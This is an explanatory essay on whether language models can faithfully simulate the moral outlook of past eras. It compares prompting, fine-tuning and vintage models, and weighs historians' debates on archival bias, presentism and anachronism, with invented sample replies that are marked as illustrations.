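# Can Language Models Faithfully Simulate the Moral Outlook of Past Eras?

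## How a language model is made to speak for another time

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, given the words so far. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on language models. Their developers trained them on writing from many places and dates, so a user can ask one to answer as a Victorian clergyman or a Boston merchant of 1770 and get a fluent reply in seconds. Some researchers have gone further and trained models only on old books and newspapers. Both approaches appeal to people because they offer the prospect of putting new questions to someone from a vanished society.

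The replies may not be trustworthy, and they are hard to check on moral questions. It is much harder to look up what a Leeds shopkeeper of 1880 thought shameful than the date of a battle. Most readers also have a firm picture of what such people were like, so a false answer that fits this picture may sound right.

### Moral outlook

*The Definition of Morality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a normative sense of "morality" from a descriptive one, in which the word refers to codes of conduct that a society or group puts forward or that an individual accepts. *Morality* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science makes the same distinction but says more about the descriptive sense, which includes what people judge good or bad and how those judgments affect their lives. A simulation of the past aims only at the descriptive sense, so it does not need to settle whether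 the Victorians were right about Sunday trading. A moral outlook here means what people of a time and place considered right, wrong, permitted or shameful, along with their reasons and disagreements.

Professed rules are the easiest part of a moral outlook to recover, because moralists wrote them down in sermons, conduct books and marriage manuals. Conduct can be quite different. Popular manuals in nineteenth-century America praised the wife who felt no passion, yet American Heritage's *The Mosher Report* describes a survey, found by the historian Carl Degler in Stanford University's archives, in which at least one group of women evidently enjoyed sex. This doesn't show that most women did, but someone who read only the manuals would never have guessed that the group existed. Conduct doesn't settle what people believed either, since a person can break a rule and still believe in it.

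A yes-or-no answer also leaves out people's reasons. Two neighbours may both condemn gambling, one as a sin against providence and the other because it takes bread from a labourer's children. People of the same era also disagree. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chronologic*, a test of how well models represent the English-speaking past, that as many differences separated people in 1876 as separate people in 2026. If so, there was no single "Victorian view" of most contested subjects, and a good simulation needs to specify whose view it aims to represent.

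### From pretraining to the chat assistant

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining. The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and returns a probability for every token that might come next. During pretraining, a program compares these probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more probable. The program repeats this across all the training text. After "she wore her Sunday", a trained model gives "best" a high probability and "turbine" a tiny one.

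The model learns whatever improves its predictions, which turns out to be a good deal. Nobody gives it rules of grammar or morals. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which a man has to write a job reference for a former colleague while secretly wanting the job himself. To continue that story well, a model must keep track of what each of them wants and knows. The paper therefore likens a base model, which is a model fresh from pretraining, to an author who has to work out the psychology of many characters. Such a character is called a persona, which *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A base model has no single persona. The opening words of a text make some speakers more likely than others, and the model continues the text accordingly.

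Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen body of text. One kind, instruction tuning, uses requests paired with suitable responses to turn a program that continues documents into one that answers questions. AI companies usually add reinforcement learning, in which people or other models score the model's responses and developers adjust its parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. These later stages are together called post-training. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a model good at predicting what one particular character would say, the helpful, honest and harmless "AI Assistant".

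This character has a present-day voice because present-day people chose it. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, sets out the values it wants Claude to have in *Claude's Constitution*. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) hope that Claude's character and values will stay stable from creative writing to technical help, and add that Claude may rebuff attempts to change its fundamental character through role-play. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also chooses defaults. According to its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users can change tone and even point of view within safety limits, but only explicit instructions can override the defaults of truthfulness and objectivity. Both policies are sensible for an assistant, but they are an awkward starting point when a student wants to hear a planter of 1850 defend slavery, because the model has been trained extensively in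 fairness and consideration as its makers understand them now.

### Three routes to a period voice

*Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, 2025) compares three ways of getting a language model to write in a period voice. This section illustrates each with the same question, "May a husband open his wife's letters?" The question and the replies are invented, and serve only to show how each method works.

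The easiest method is persona prompting, which means instructing a present-day model to answer as a person of a stated time, place or group. The prompt, the text a user or researcher enters, might be, "You are a shopkeeper in Leeds in 1880. May a husband open his wife's letters?" The model might answer, "A man is master in his own house, sir, though I should think poorly of one who made a habit of it." The researcher may add samples of period prose for the model to follow. Underwood and colleagues told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, that a passage came from a 1913 book and asked for at least 200 more words in the same style, giving one example in some runs and twenty in others. Prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, which still contain everything it learned about the years after 1880. It only makes some continuations more likely. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and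 colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a period persona as role-play and distinguishes it from a model whose training data stops at a given date.

With fine-tuning, the researcher trains the same present-day model further on period text. The question about letters can now be asked without instructions to play a role, and the answer leans towards the idiom of the added passages: "The seal of a letter is sacred, and the husband who breaks it forfeits a confidence which no authority can restore to him." In one experiment, Underwood and colleagues used about two thousand pairs of passage and continuation from books of 1905 to 1914. For another, they picked 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, then part of Germany, or beriberi, which writers of the time often blamed on a fungus, and wrote a question that each passage would answer. Tuning on roughly 200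 of these passages cost $29.50. Fine-tuning does change the model's parameters, but a few hundred passages are very little beside the modern text it was first trained on, and the influence of that text remains.

The third route is to pretrain a new model only on texts from before a chosen date, the cutoff. The result is called a vintage model. GPT-1914, the small prototype that Underwood and colleagues used, was trained on books published between 1880 and 1914. Training took 90 hours on eight processors, at an imputed cost of $1,440. A vintage base model given the bare question may well continue the text instead of answering, for example with "May a wife open her husband's? These questions reach us from a subscriber at Bath." To get an answer, the researcher must either write the opening of a text that would contain one or add instruction tuning, and ordinary instruction data would reintroduce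 the modern assistant. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, therefore began tuning their vintage model with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks, while Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, restricted the responses to vocabulary from historical sources. A vintage model should have no later ideas to suppress, apart from leakage, the later information that gets in despite the cutoff. Its conversations are still artificial, because there are no genuine exchanges between a questioner of today and a respondent of 1914 to train on.

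### Two ways of questioning a model

Once a model is ready, a researcher can measure the probability it assigns to a sentence or have it generate text. These methods produce different kinds of evidence, which are easy to confuse.

Reading probabilities, or likelihood scoring, uses what the model computes anyway. Take a context *C*, which is whatever text comes first, and a sentence *s* made up of the tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$. The probability of the sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Since the product of many small numbers is tiny, researchers add logarithms instead:

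$$\log P(s \mid C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid C, t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Suppose the context is "For a husband to open his wife's letters is", and a model assigns a probability of 0.0004 to "an insult to her" and 0.0001 to "his plain right". The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −7.8 and −9.2, and the first ending is four times as likely as the second.

That ratio describes wording in a certain kind of text, and the people who wrote about opening letters were mostly arguing for a view. It does not show that four husbands in five respected their wives' post, or that four people in five thought they should. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) warns against confusing the probability of a response with the probability of what the response describes. Sentence length also affects the result, because every extra token lowers the total, which is why Underwood and colleagues, in *Chronologic*,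 use scores per token. Style matters too, since a phrase can be improbable for 1880 even when the opinion it expresses was common. The usual remedy is to compare a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in the point at issue.

In free generation, the model writes a reply using the same kind of probabilities. A program uses them to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. Unless the program always picks the most likely token, a second run may produce a different reply, perhaps with the opposite opinion, so a single answer is only one sample of what the model might say. A historian or another model then has to judge whether the answer fits the period. Free generation is often the only practical choice with commercial systems, whose makers may not release the probabilities, and with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer.

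The difference between likelihood scores and freely written answers matters a great deal for research. According to *Chronologic*, likelihood scores can show that a model reflects the probabilities that governed a period's writing. A historian of manners could test how the probability of a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book changes with the stated date, country or genre. A good freely written answer shows only that the model can produce at least one reply that suits the context. That may be enough for a classroom chatbot, but it reveals little about how common the opinion was or what else people were saying.

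Researchers also use a halfway procedure, showing the model both sentences and asking which is better. They run each pair in both orders because some models favour whichever option comes first. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) describes likelihood scoring as a test of whether a model uses a norm, and the direct question as a test of whether it knows the norm. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, loosely compares the two methods to production and comprehension in people, and argues that neither has to be the one true measure. Both works are about language, but the distinction also applies to morals. A model might pick the correct rule about letters for 1880 when a researcher asks, and still write stories in which husbands act as if the rule did not exist.

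### Who asks, and what a wrong answer would cost

Students are probably the most likely to be misled. *Chronologic* notes that a student who types "what did Victorians think about divorce?" has no easy way to check whether the reply is accurate or a caricature. The student will tend to remember it as history. A museum that put a simulated mill-owner in its gallery would run the same risk. Visitors assume that a curator has checked the labels and may trust the figure for the same reason, but no curator can check every answer in advance.

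Psychologists want to survey people who are no longer alive. Archives cannot answer new questions, and, as Yakura and colleagues observe, living witnesses remember the past in light of what has happened to them since. Researchers already try using model answers in place of survey answers from living people, a practice called silicon sampling, and they hope to extend it to the dead. If the model's answers are wrong, a paper about how people thought in 1900 will instead describe a collection of books, or a chat assistant imitating the period. Yakura and colleagues concede that talking to such a model does not establish what a historical population believed.

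Historians cannot rerun the past, so they have a more ambitious use in mind for these models. The New Woman novel, fiction about women who wanted independence, plausibly changed attitudes to marriage in the early twentieth century, but the size of the effect is still largely guesswork. Underwood and colleagues suggest fine-tuning models with and without the novels and measuring the difference in what they produce. The comparison only works if the model without the novels otherwise represents its period fairly. If it was already trained on a century of later writing about marriage, leaving out the novels will not remove their influence, and the historian may conclude that they had little effect.

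Consistent errors in one direction do the most harm to research on moral change, which aims to measure the difference between a past outlook and a later one. A simulation that gives people in 1850 present-day attitudes makes that difference look too small, and a caricature makes it look too large. One model could well do both, softening its answers on slavery while exaggerating them on sex, and researchers would then be wrong about even the order in which attitudes changed.

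## What a simulation of the past could be faithful to

Psychologists want to know whether their findings about living people also held for people in the past. Atari and Henrich (2023) want historical psychology to use computer analysis of texts, as a step towards a science of the mind that includes the past. Until recently the available evidence was indirect, since it wasn't produced to answer psychologists' questions. Michael Varnum, a social psychologist at Arizona State University, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Ghosts of Ancient Civilizations Help Us Connect with Bygone Cultures?* that researchers like him infer past values from records of marriage, divorce and crime, or from the words in old books.

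*Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools* (Varnum, Baumard and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more direct method, in which researchers would build models on historical texts and give them the kinds of surveys and experiments they give living volunteers. Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s* quotes the paper's hope that "these faux individuals can reflect the psychology of past societies". One of the paper's examples is comparing how Vikings, ancient Romans and early modern Japanese cooperate in economic games, in which players decide how to share money or whether to trust each other. Prairie Institute's *Call for PhD*, a later advertisement for a doctoral student, describes populations of "virtual ancestors" and how a researcher could estimate their belief in free will or concern for purity.

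The proposal rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The surviving texts of an era carry its outlook.
2. A model trained on those texts learns the pattern in them.
3. The model's answers reveal that pattern.
4. The pattern holds for the people of the era.

The experiments in later sections test the second and third premises, which are about the model. The first and last are about how writing relates to people, so better engineering can't make them true. Even if a model captured every regularity in the printed English of 1845, a researcher would still have to show that people who never published thought similarly.

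The proposal sometimes refers to writers and sometimes to whole societies. Underwood and colleagues quote the hope, expressed in the proposal, of reproducing the "collective mentality of the historical people whose writings were used to build them". Read strictly, that phrase covers only people who wrote. "Past societies" includes everyone, so the proposal needs the fourth premise to generalise from writers to societies. Varnum and his co-authors recognise this as the weak point, warning that surviving texts are probably unrepresentative and could be hard to generalise from. Both sides accept that the record is biased, but they differ over how much a researcher can still learn from it.

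### How the record is selected

In *Silencing the Past* (1995), the anthropologist Michel-Rolph Trouillot argued that silences enter history at four moments: when people create sources, when they assemble archives, when they retrieve facts to build a narrative, and when they decide in retrospect what mattered. His main case was the Haitian Revolution. European observers found it so hard to imagine enslaved people carrying out their own political programme that they misdescribed the revolution as it happened. A vintage model inherits such silences from its training texts, and its makers add more when they choose what to scan and include.

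A nine-year-old girl working in a Lancashire cotton mill in 1845 probably never wrote about her work. Around 1840, roughly a third of grooms and half of brides in England and Wales signed the marriage register with a mark instead of their name, and signing a name takes far less schooling than writing a letter. If anyone recorded the girl's words, it was most likely an official writing down her answers to questions he had chosen.

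Genre affects what literate people write down. People write pamphlets to change something or prevent a change, so a model trained on pamphlets would learn about child labour mainly as a controversy, even though many parents may have regarded it as a plain fact of life. Attitudes that everybody shares can leave little trace because nobody needs to argue for them. A mill's wage book has the opposite defect, since it records what a girl earned but not whether anyone thought she should be working.

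The
 historical record also depends on what people preserve. Families burn letters, institutions keep the papers they have a use for, and later taste affects which works are remembered. Science News' *AI can measure our cultural history. But is it accurate?* describes how the psychologist Nicolas Baumard, one of Varnum's co-authors, and his team studied romantic love in fiction across 3,800 years. They gathered summaries of literary works through Wikipedia lists on the history of literature, then counted terms such as "lovesick". The results supported the idea that economic growth led to more love stories. That may well be right, but the study could not count tales that nobody later thought worth listing. Baumard acknowledges that such research covers "a fraction of humanity."

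Digitisation narrows the record again. *The Archive is Not a Toy* (Polay, Farr and Jack, 2026) criticises Talkie, the vintage model from Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, on these grounds. Talkie's makers list only printed sources: books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. Much of what people wrote was never printed, much of what was printed has never been scanned, and most scanned manuscripts still lack a transcription that a computer could read. Copyright also limits the sources, and Duvenaud said they chose 1930 because it was the most recent date with "almost zero legal headaches". The effect shows in how the model describes itself. When the historian Benjamin Breen asked seventy copies of Talkie who they were, the personas in their answers were overwhelmingly men, with a surprising number in London (*Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*,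 Res Obscura, 2026).

Polay and her co-authors also worry about how casual users will interpret the answers. Talkie has generated the statement that a woman is intellectually inferior to a man. They think it was largely the white elite who held this view, but a user may assume everybody did. The warning is fair, but they offer no evidence for their claim about who held the view. If elite men wrote most of the record, it can't show whether farmhands agreed with them.

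The first premise therefore holds only in a weaker form. Texts record some of an era's outlook, but mostly what literate people thought worth writing down and others later chose to keep and scan.

### The validity ladder

Poibeau (2026) takes the objection further in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?*, and argues that historical models capture the structure of surviving archives, with all their biases of literacy, genre and preservation, rather than simulating past minds or populations. Poibeau doesn't conclude that the models are useless, and offers a "validity ladder" that separates claims about texts, discourse and populations so that researchers can ask which of these a model's output supports.

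A worked example shows how much the evidence has to grow from one rung to the next. Suppose a researcher asks a model, "May a child of nine work in a mill?" and has it answer as a mill owner, a Chartist and a clergyman of the 1840s. Chartists belonged to a mass movement for working men's right to vote. The law of the time said yes: the Factory Act of 1833 barred most textile mills from employing children under nine, and the Act of 1844 lowered the age to eight while cutting children's hours to about six and a half a day. Imagine that the model gives these replies, which are invented here:

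- Mill owner: "She may, and her mother will be glad of the wages."
- Chartist: "Pay her father fairly and she need never enter your gate."
- Clergyman: "She may, provided she has her schooling and her Sabbath."

**Claims about texts** concern a particular set of documents. The owner's reply might suggest that defenders of child labour in the training collection often appeal to the family's need for money. To support this claim, the researcher needs to know what the collection contains and when each item was written, and then find and count the relevant passages. The model's answer alone is only a lead. It suggests that the training text made such a sentence likely after such a prompt, though later fine-tuning could also be responsible. A good lead is still valuable when a historian has forty thousand pamphlets to search.

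**Claims about discourse** concern what people of a certain kind could say in public and the terms they argued in. "Chartists blamed child labour on men's low wages" is one example. A single collection is no longer enough, because the pattern might come from one prolific editor. The researcher would want Chartist newspapers such as the *Northern Star*, reports of meetings and opponents' replies, and would check that the pattern remains when any one source is left out. Someone who knows the period would also have to confirm that the words meant then what they seem to mean now. Underwood and colleagues ask for such a judgment when they test whether an American Quaker periodical of the 1860s could have said a given thing about the treatment of Indians. If all three mill replies pass these checks, the researcher may conclude that people in the 1840s could argue these positions in public and associated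 them with these groups, but would not know how many people held them.

**Claims about populations** concern how common a view was, for example "most Lancashire parents thought it acceptable for a child of nine to work in a mill". Testing them requires evidence about people who took no part in the printed debate, ideally from a sample with a known relation to the whole population. Without such a sample, agreement among petitions, school attendance records and witness testimony might suffice, provided the researcher can say who is missing from each. Employment figures are limited evidence of approval, since a mother could send her daughter to the mill because she badly needed the money and still think it shameful.

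Nobody polled Lancashire in 1845, so the highest standard of faithfulness may be out of reach for this question. Underwood and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own test, which relies on published writing. They note that a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850 would need a different benchmark, one "very difficult indeed to construct". Asking the model a thousand times doesn't help, because every reply draws on the same archive and the number of replies doesn't show how many parents agreed. Yakura and colleagues build this restriction into their method by requiring that the training texts support any interpretation a researcher places on the model.

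Researchers can move from claims about texts to claims about a whole people without noticing. Science News describes a study in which Edward Slingerland, an expert on Chinese philosophy, and a colleague looked for the word *xin*, roughly "heart", in more than 600 texts from before 221 BC. Coders sorted sixty random passages by context, then applied the resulting categories to the rest, noting where *xin* contrasted with words for the body. The researchers concluded that early Chinese people distinguished mind from body. The count is good evidence about the texts and, because there are so many, probably about learned discourse too. But most early Chinese people were farmers who left no texts, so the study can't show whether they made the same distinction.

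### Why an era may have no single outlook

Better evidence about the population might not reveal a single Victorian view of mill children, because even people from similar backgrounds disagreed. John Fielden and John Bright both came from cotton-manufacturing families in the north of England and sat in Parliament. In 1847 Fielden led the campaign for the law that limited women and young people in textile mills to ten hours a day, and Bright opposed it. The instruction "answer as a mill owner of the 1840s" fits both men, so it doesn't specify which view the model should give.

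The clergy were also divided. In 1843 the government proposed factory schools under the control of the Church of England, but dropped the plan because Protestants outside that church objected so strongly. A vicar and a Methodist preacher could have agreed that the girl needed schooling but quarrelled bitterly over who should provide it. A Chartist who denounced child labour at meetings might still have relied partly on a child's wages to support his family.

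An average can misrepresent everybody. If half of a town firmly approves of something and the other half firmly condemns it, an answer of "with some reservations" expresses a view that nobody held. A simulation faithful to a population would have to reproduce the proportion of people who held each view, whereas fidelity to discourse requires the range of positions and some sense of who took which, which is much more attainable.

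Underwood and colleagues build this into their test. One question asks how central the British official Thomas Macaulay was to the rise of Western education in India, and the model has to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, did in 1922. Basu stressed that Indians had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his famous minute. A British government commission of 1882 had treated Macaulay's advocacy as decisive. The commission's answer is authentic for its period, but it counts as wrong in this test because the question asks for Basu's view.

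### What defenders can reply

The simplest reply is that the people who dominate the record are worth studying in their own right. Members of Parliament and those who lobbied them made the law under which the mill girl worked, so their arguments mattered to her whether or not her parents shared them. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth's *History LLMs* reports on a workshop where Chen, Duffy and Weigand presented a study of this kind, which used language models to trace how biological, analytical and social meanings of "race" shifted in British scientific writing over the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Since scientists are the subject, the lack of records from everyone else doesn't weaken the study. This reply succeeds only by giving up the fourth premise, because the researcher now has to write "British men of science" where the original proposal had "past societies".

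Others hope to widen the sample. At the same workshop, Cummins and Noble presented work that used the religious language in British wills from 1300 to 1850 to separate sincere from nominal faith, and Ash and Xue used proverbs to measure values such as the work ethic. Court records preserve the speech of people who would never have published anything. Letters and diaries can contain doubts that their writers kept out of print. All of these sources have biases too. People who made wills usually had something to leave, and witnesses in court had good reason to be careful. But the biases differ, so when a will, a diary and a trial record agree, they are better evidence for a historian than many more pamphlets would be.

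More varied sources reveal more positions, but they don't show how common each one was. When Underwood and colleagues chose the 187 texts for their test, they looked for neglected voices, including women, a formerly enslaved man and writers who published English books in Bombay or Peking. They still say that the collection is not a probability sample.

Breen's bolder plan is to use probate inventories, parish registers and court testimony to simulate a thousand ordinary people of late eighteenth-century France and have them debate whether to overthrow the monarchy. The records could give each person a trade, a household and perhaps some debts. The model would have to supply most of their opinions about the king, because inventories don't record political views. Breen accepts that the exercise could not reveal what happened in 1789 and offers it as structured speculation.

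Varnum himself suggests a statistical correction. Psychologists know a good deal about how social class affects people today, so they could weight a model's answers to allow for the missing classes. The difficulty is easy to see in a formula. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population that belongs to the groups whose writing survives, $p$ the share of those groups who approve of mill work for children, and $q$ the share of everyone else who approve. Approval in the whole population is then

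$$P = \lambda p + (1-\lambda)\,q$$

Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.1 and that a flawless model correctly estimates $p$ as 0.8. If we know nothing about $q$ except that it lies between 0 and 1, $P$ could be anything from 0.08 to 0.98. Weighting narrows this range only if the researcher assumes a value for $q$, and Varnum's method would base that value on present-day class differences. Whether class shaped moral views in 1845 as it does now is one of the questions historical psychology is supposed to answer. Varnum calls the remedy imperfect and also suggests checking the models against other historical records, which is the better suggestion because those records might contain actual information about $q$.

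Historians have methods that a model lacks for learning about people whose own words are missing from the record. Polay and colleagues point out that historians have mapped the lives of enslaved people from colonial ledgers and treat absence from the record as evidence. A language model learns to predict the words in its training text, so it gets no training signal from what people were unable to write down.

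### Mental furniture

Breen argues that if a user asks a model playing Abraham Lincoln about his depression or his private reasoning on emancipation, the result is historical fiction, because models have no privileged access to the inner lives of the people whose words they were trained on. Breen would rather aim at a period's "mental furniture", which a model might help to explore. Breen describes this as the assumptions, authorities, vocabularies and reflexive associations that structure a person's possible thoughts.

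Breen's example is Athanasius Kircher, a seventeenth-century Jesuit who wrote on a wide range of subjects. A researcher could fine-tune a vintage model on Kircher's complete works and ask it about volcanoes, magnetism or the Tower of Babel. The interesting results would be the authorities cited in its answers and the confident claims that no scholar would make today. Breen has tried a simpler version with the English writer Thomas Browne, giving a present-day model a list of the concepts in one of Browne's books instead of just telling it to be Browne.

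The idea goes back to the French historian Lucien Febvre. In *The Problem of Unbelief in the Sixteenth Century* (1942), he argued against scholars who believed that the comic writer François Rabelais was secretly an atheist. Febvre replied that they were crediting Rabelais with a thought his age could hardly support. He examined the period's *outillage mental*, or mental equipment, which included its science, religious routines and language. French then lacked words such as "absolute" and "relative", and Febvre thought that without them it would have been very hard to construct a systematic philosophy that left out God.

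Breen cites Fernand Braudel, Febvre's younger colleague, for the phrase "limits of the possible", which Breen uses to mean the limits on what people in a given era could think. Braudel used the phrase as the subtitle of a book mainly about material life, such as what people could grow, build and carry before industry. He came closer to Breen's meaning in a 1958 essay, where he called mental frameworks prisons that last for centuries and gave Febvre's study of Rabelais as an example.

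For the mill question, this approach would examine how Victorians argued, rather than whether "the Victorians" approved. A researcher could check whether a model cites scripture, medicine or political economy when discussing factory children, and whether it mentions the family's wages unprompted. Opponents often share these ways of arguing. In the factory debates of the 1840s, both sides argued over who counted as a "free agent", able to bargain over hours without the protection of the law. Bright and Fielden could use the same phrase and vote against each other, so disagreement within an era is much less of a problem for this approach. Because these are claims about discourse, a researcher would have to support them with several independent collections and a historian's reading.

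Febvre's method has a weakness that carries over to language models. In *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976), Carlo Ginzburg objected that Febvre wrote about sixteenth-century people as if they shared one mentality regardless of class. Ginzburg studied Menocchio, a miller in north-eastern Italy who told the Inquisition that the world had formed out of chaos as cheese forms out of milk, and that the angels had appeared in it like worms. We know of his cosmology only because the inquisitors wrote it down. A model trained on the printed books of Menocchio's time would presumably give it a very low probability, and a researcher who assumed that improbable ideas were unthinkable would conclude that nobody could have believed it.

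## Presentism and anachronism, in historians and in models

Febvre may have been too quick to rule out unbelief in the sixteenth century, but he was attacking a real error, anachronism, which he called the worst sin a historian could commit. An anachronism is a word, fact, idea or attitude placed in a period where it does not belong. Its most common cause is presentism, the habit of reading or judging the past through the concepts, knowledge or standards of the present. Anachronism can also occur without presentism, as when a novelist gives a Victorian banker a Tudor oath.

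Historians use the word "presentism" for several habits, some of which they can't avoid. In *In Defense of Presentism*, Armitage (2023) counts at least five meanings and complains that his colleagues condemn presentism without defining it. Four habits matter for judging a model's moral answers: using later words and concepts, letting knowledge of the outcome shape the account, judging by present standards, and choosing questions because they interest people now. Distinguishing them is useful because correcting one may not correct the others. For example, checking an answer against a list of period vocabulary will catch modern phrases but not a modern moral judgment expressed in period words.

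Suppose a user asks a model to answer as a British army officer in 1830. A fellow officer has called him a liar in front of the whole mess, and the user asks whether he must fight. The law treated killing a man in a duel as murder, but an officer who ignored such an insult could lose his place in the regiment. The Duke of Wellington had fought a duel in 1829, while he was Prime Minister. The officer's replies below are invented.

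### Later words and concepts

"I won't give in to peer pressure" is an easy anachronism to catch, because the phrase belongs to the twentieth century and a program could flag it. Vocabulary can also mislead, since some words that sound modern are not. Phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull, used the term "self-esteem" in the 1820s. A model can also express a modern idea in period words, as when an officer of 1830 responds to an insult with "He speaks so because he thinks meanly of himself, poor fellow, and he wants a friend more than a bullet." The officer would have known all of these words, but he would probably have taken the insult as an attack on his standing among other gentlemen, not as a symptom of the speaker's unhappiness. A kindly chaplain might have said the same thing, but as the officer's answer it leaves out his concern for his standing.

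In *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969), the historian Quentin Skinner proposed the rule that we cannot describe what people were doing in terms they could not have understood. One of his examples was Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century writer who distinguished the executive role of a ruler from the legislative role of the people. Modern readers took this for the separation of powers, the doctrine that keeping the two roles apart protects liberty. Marsilius was following Aristotle and had no such purpose, and the arguments behind the doctrine appeared only about two centuries after his death. Skinner also denied that philosophy has perennial problems. Critics have disputed that claim, but the rule can hold without it.

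Historians still need later concepts to explain the past. Gangl (2022), in *History Now! On Presentism and a Strange Online Debate in American Historiography*, points out that scholars don't write the history of Sumer in Sumerian, and that economic historians describe conditions that nobody at the time could have described. A historian may therefore write that regiments enforced conformity among peers. A model simulating an officer can't use later concepts in this way, because the officer speaks in the first person. Skinner's rule applies more strictly to the model than to the historian, because the model presents every sentence as something the officer could have meant.

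### Hindsight about outcomes

Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, criticized historians who described England's past as progress towards modern liberty, led by Protestants and by the Whigs, the party that had championed Parliament against the Crown. Such a historian starts from the present and looks for people in the past who resemble us. He draws a line from Martin Luther through the Whigs to modern freedom, then forgets that he drew it and treats it as a chain of causes. Because no history can include everything, he keeps what seems important "from our point of view" and leaves out what might not fit the line. Butterfield thought it better to see the modern world as the result of a clash between Protestants and Catholics, and often a result that neither side had wanted.

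Butterfield's complaint differs from Skinner's. Jardine (2003) found Butterfield's main concerns far from those of later historians of science, who used "Whiggish" to mean imposing our categories on people who lacked them. A historian could describe Luther entirely in sixteenth-century terms and still make him the hero of a story whose ending nobody at the time knew.

The officer commits this fault if he says, "Duelling is a dying custom, and I shall not be among its last fools." Duelling had all but vanished from England a generation later, but in 1830 reformers could only hope for this, and the officer had no good reason to be sure of it. A model can also let the outcome shape its tone without mentioning it, so that a man who refuses to fight sounds calm and far-sighted, while one who accepts sounds uneasy, as if he suspected that later generations would disapprove. One way to check is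 to ask for the best case for duelling and see whether the speaker argues as confidently as its real defenders did or concedes halfway through.

Historians can legitimately use hindsight when they write in their own voices. Gangl borrows an example from the philosopher Arthur Danto, in which a historian of physics may write that a universal genius was born in 1642, although nobody at Newton's birth could sensibly have said so. A simulated person from the past, like the people at the birth, cannot sensibly speak with knowledge of what came later.

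### Judgement by present standards

Lynn Hunt, then president of the American Historical Association, criticized moral presentism in *Against Presentism* (Perspectives on History, 2002). She argued that people who interpret the past through present concerns usually end up finding themselves morally superior. They point out that the Greeks had slavery, that David Hume was a racist, and that European women endorsed empire. Hunt objected to the self-congratulation, but she did not think these findings irrelevant or recommend complete relativism. When she taught Hegel's lectures on the philosophy of history, her students first seized on his racist remarks about Africa. They then noticed that their own condescension relied on Hegel's idea that later people are better placed to grasp the truth, and that their successors would one day have the same advantage over them.

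In the duelling example, a presentist model might answer, "I shall refuse. No insult can justify taking a life." But this answer could also be authentic. Clergymen in 1830 preached that duelling was murder, and the law also treated it as murder. The refusal alone doesn't show presentism, so a researcher has to look at the reasons given for it. A devout officer might fear God's judgment for killing a man, or think of the other man's widow. A speech about handling disagreement constructively would be much more suspicious.

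A model can also misrepresent how common a view was, even if each response is believable on its own. If a researcher runs the prompt a hundred times and ninety-five officers refuse to fight, the model has turned a minority position into the norm. Nobody knows the true refusal rate, but if nearly every officer had refused, there would have been very few duels.

Some models answer in character as an officer and then add a note condemning duelling. The note needn't make the simulation less faithful, because the user can tell the officer's views from the assistant's. It is much harder to notice when the model has softened the officer's own views.

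A simulated judgement that agrees with ours is presentist only if it doesn't fit the speaker. If a simulated slave trader of 1750 condemns the trade, the model has probably given him the views of a later period, but a captive of the time could have condemned it without any modern influence. Telling a model to respect "the values of the time" can also distort the past if the model takes those values only from the people who held power.

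### Questions chosen by present interest

The officer would have asked whether the other man was enough of a gentleman to fight, or whether an apology on the duelling ground would satisfy honour. A user today is more likely to ask whether duelling was really about masculinity. Butterfield similarly contrasts a writer focused on the present, who asks how religious liberty arose, with a historian immersed in the sixteenth century, who asks why people were so inclined to persecute others. Either question can lead to good history, but a researcher would look for different evidence to answer each.

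Historians argued fiercely over this habit in August 2022, when James Sweet, a historian of Africa and Hunt's successor as president, published a column in *Perspectives on History*. Sweet thought too many colleagues read the past through contemporary social justice issues such as race and gender, and ignored the values of people in their own times. He described a tour of Elmina Castle, a former slave-trading depot in Ghana. The guide had geared it to African Americans, though fewer than one percent of the captives who passed through the castle reached North America, and said nothing about African warfare or slavery. Sweet also criticised Justice Samuel Alito's opinion overturning *Roe v. Wade* for claiming an unbroken tradition of punishing abortion and ignoring precedents that punished it only after "quickening", when a woman first feels the fetus move.

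The abortion example matters for simulations because a modern argument can omit a moral distinction that was very important to people in the past. If a user asks a model whether people in 1750 "supported abortion", the wording doesn't allow for a speaker whose answer depended on whether quickening had occurred. A helpful model may answer yes or no when it would be more faithful to ask how far along the woman was.

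The column caused so much anger that Sweet added an apology two days later. He regretted giving the impression that questions arising from absence, grief and memory mattered less than questions asked from positions of power. His critics had a strong case here. Gangl cites the historian Joan Scott's reply that marginalised groups were the first to bring their own histories into a discipline that had overlooked them. Present interests have therefore corrected the historical record as well as distorted it.

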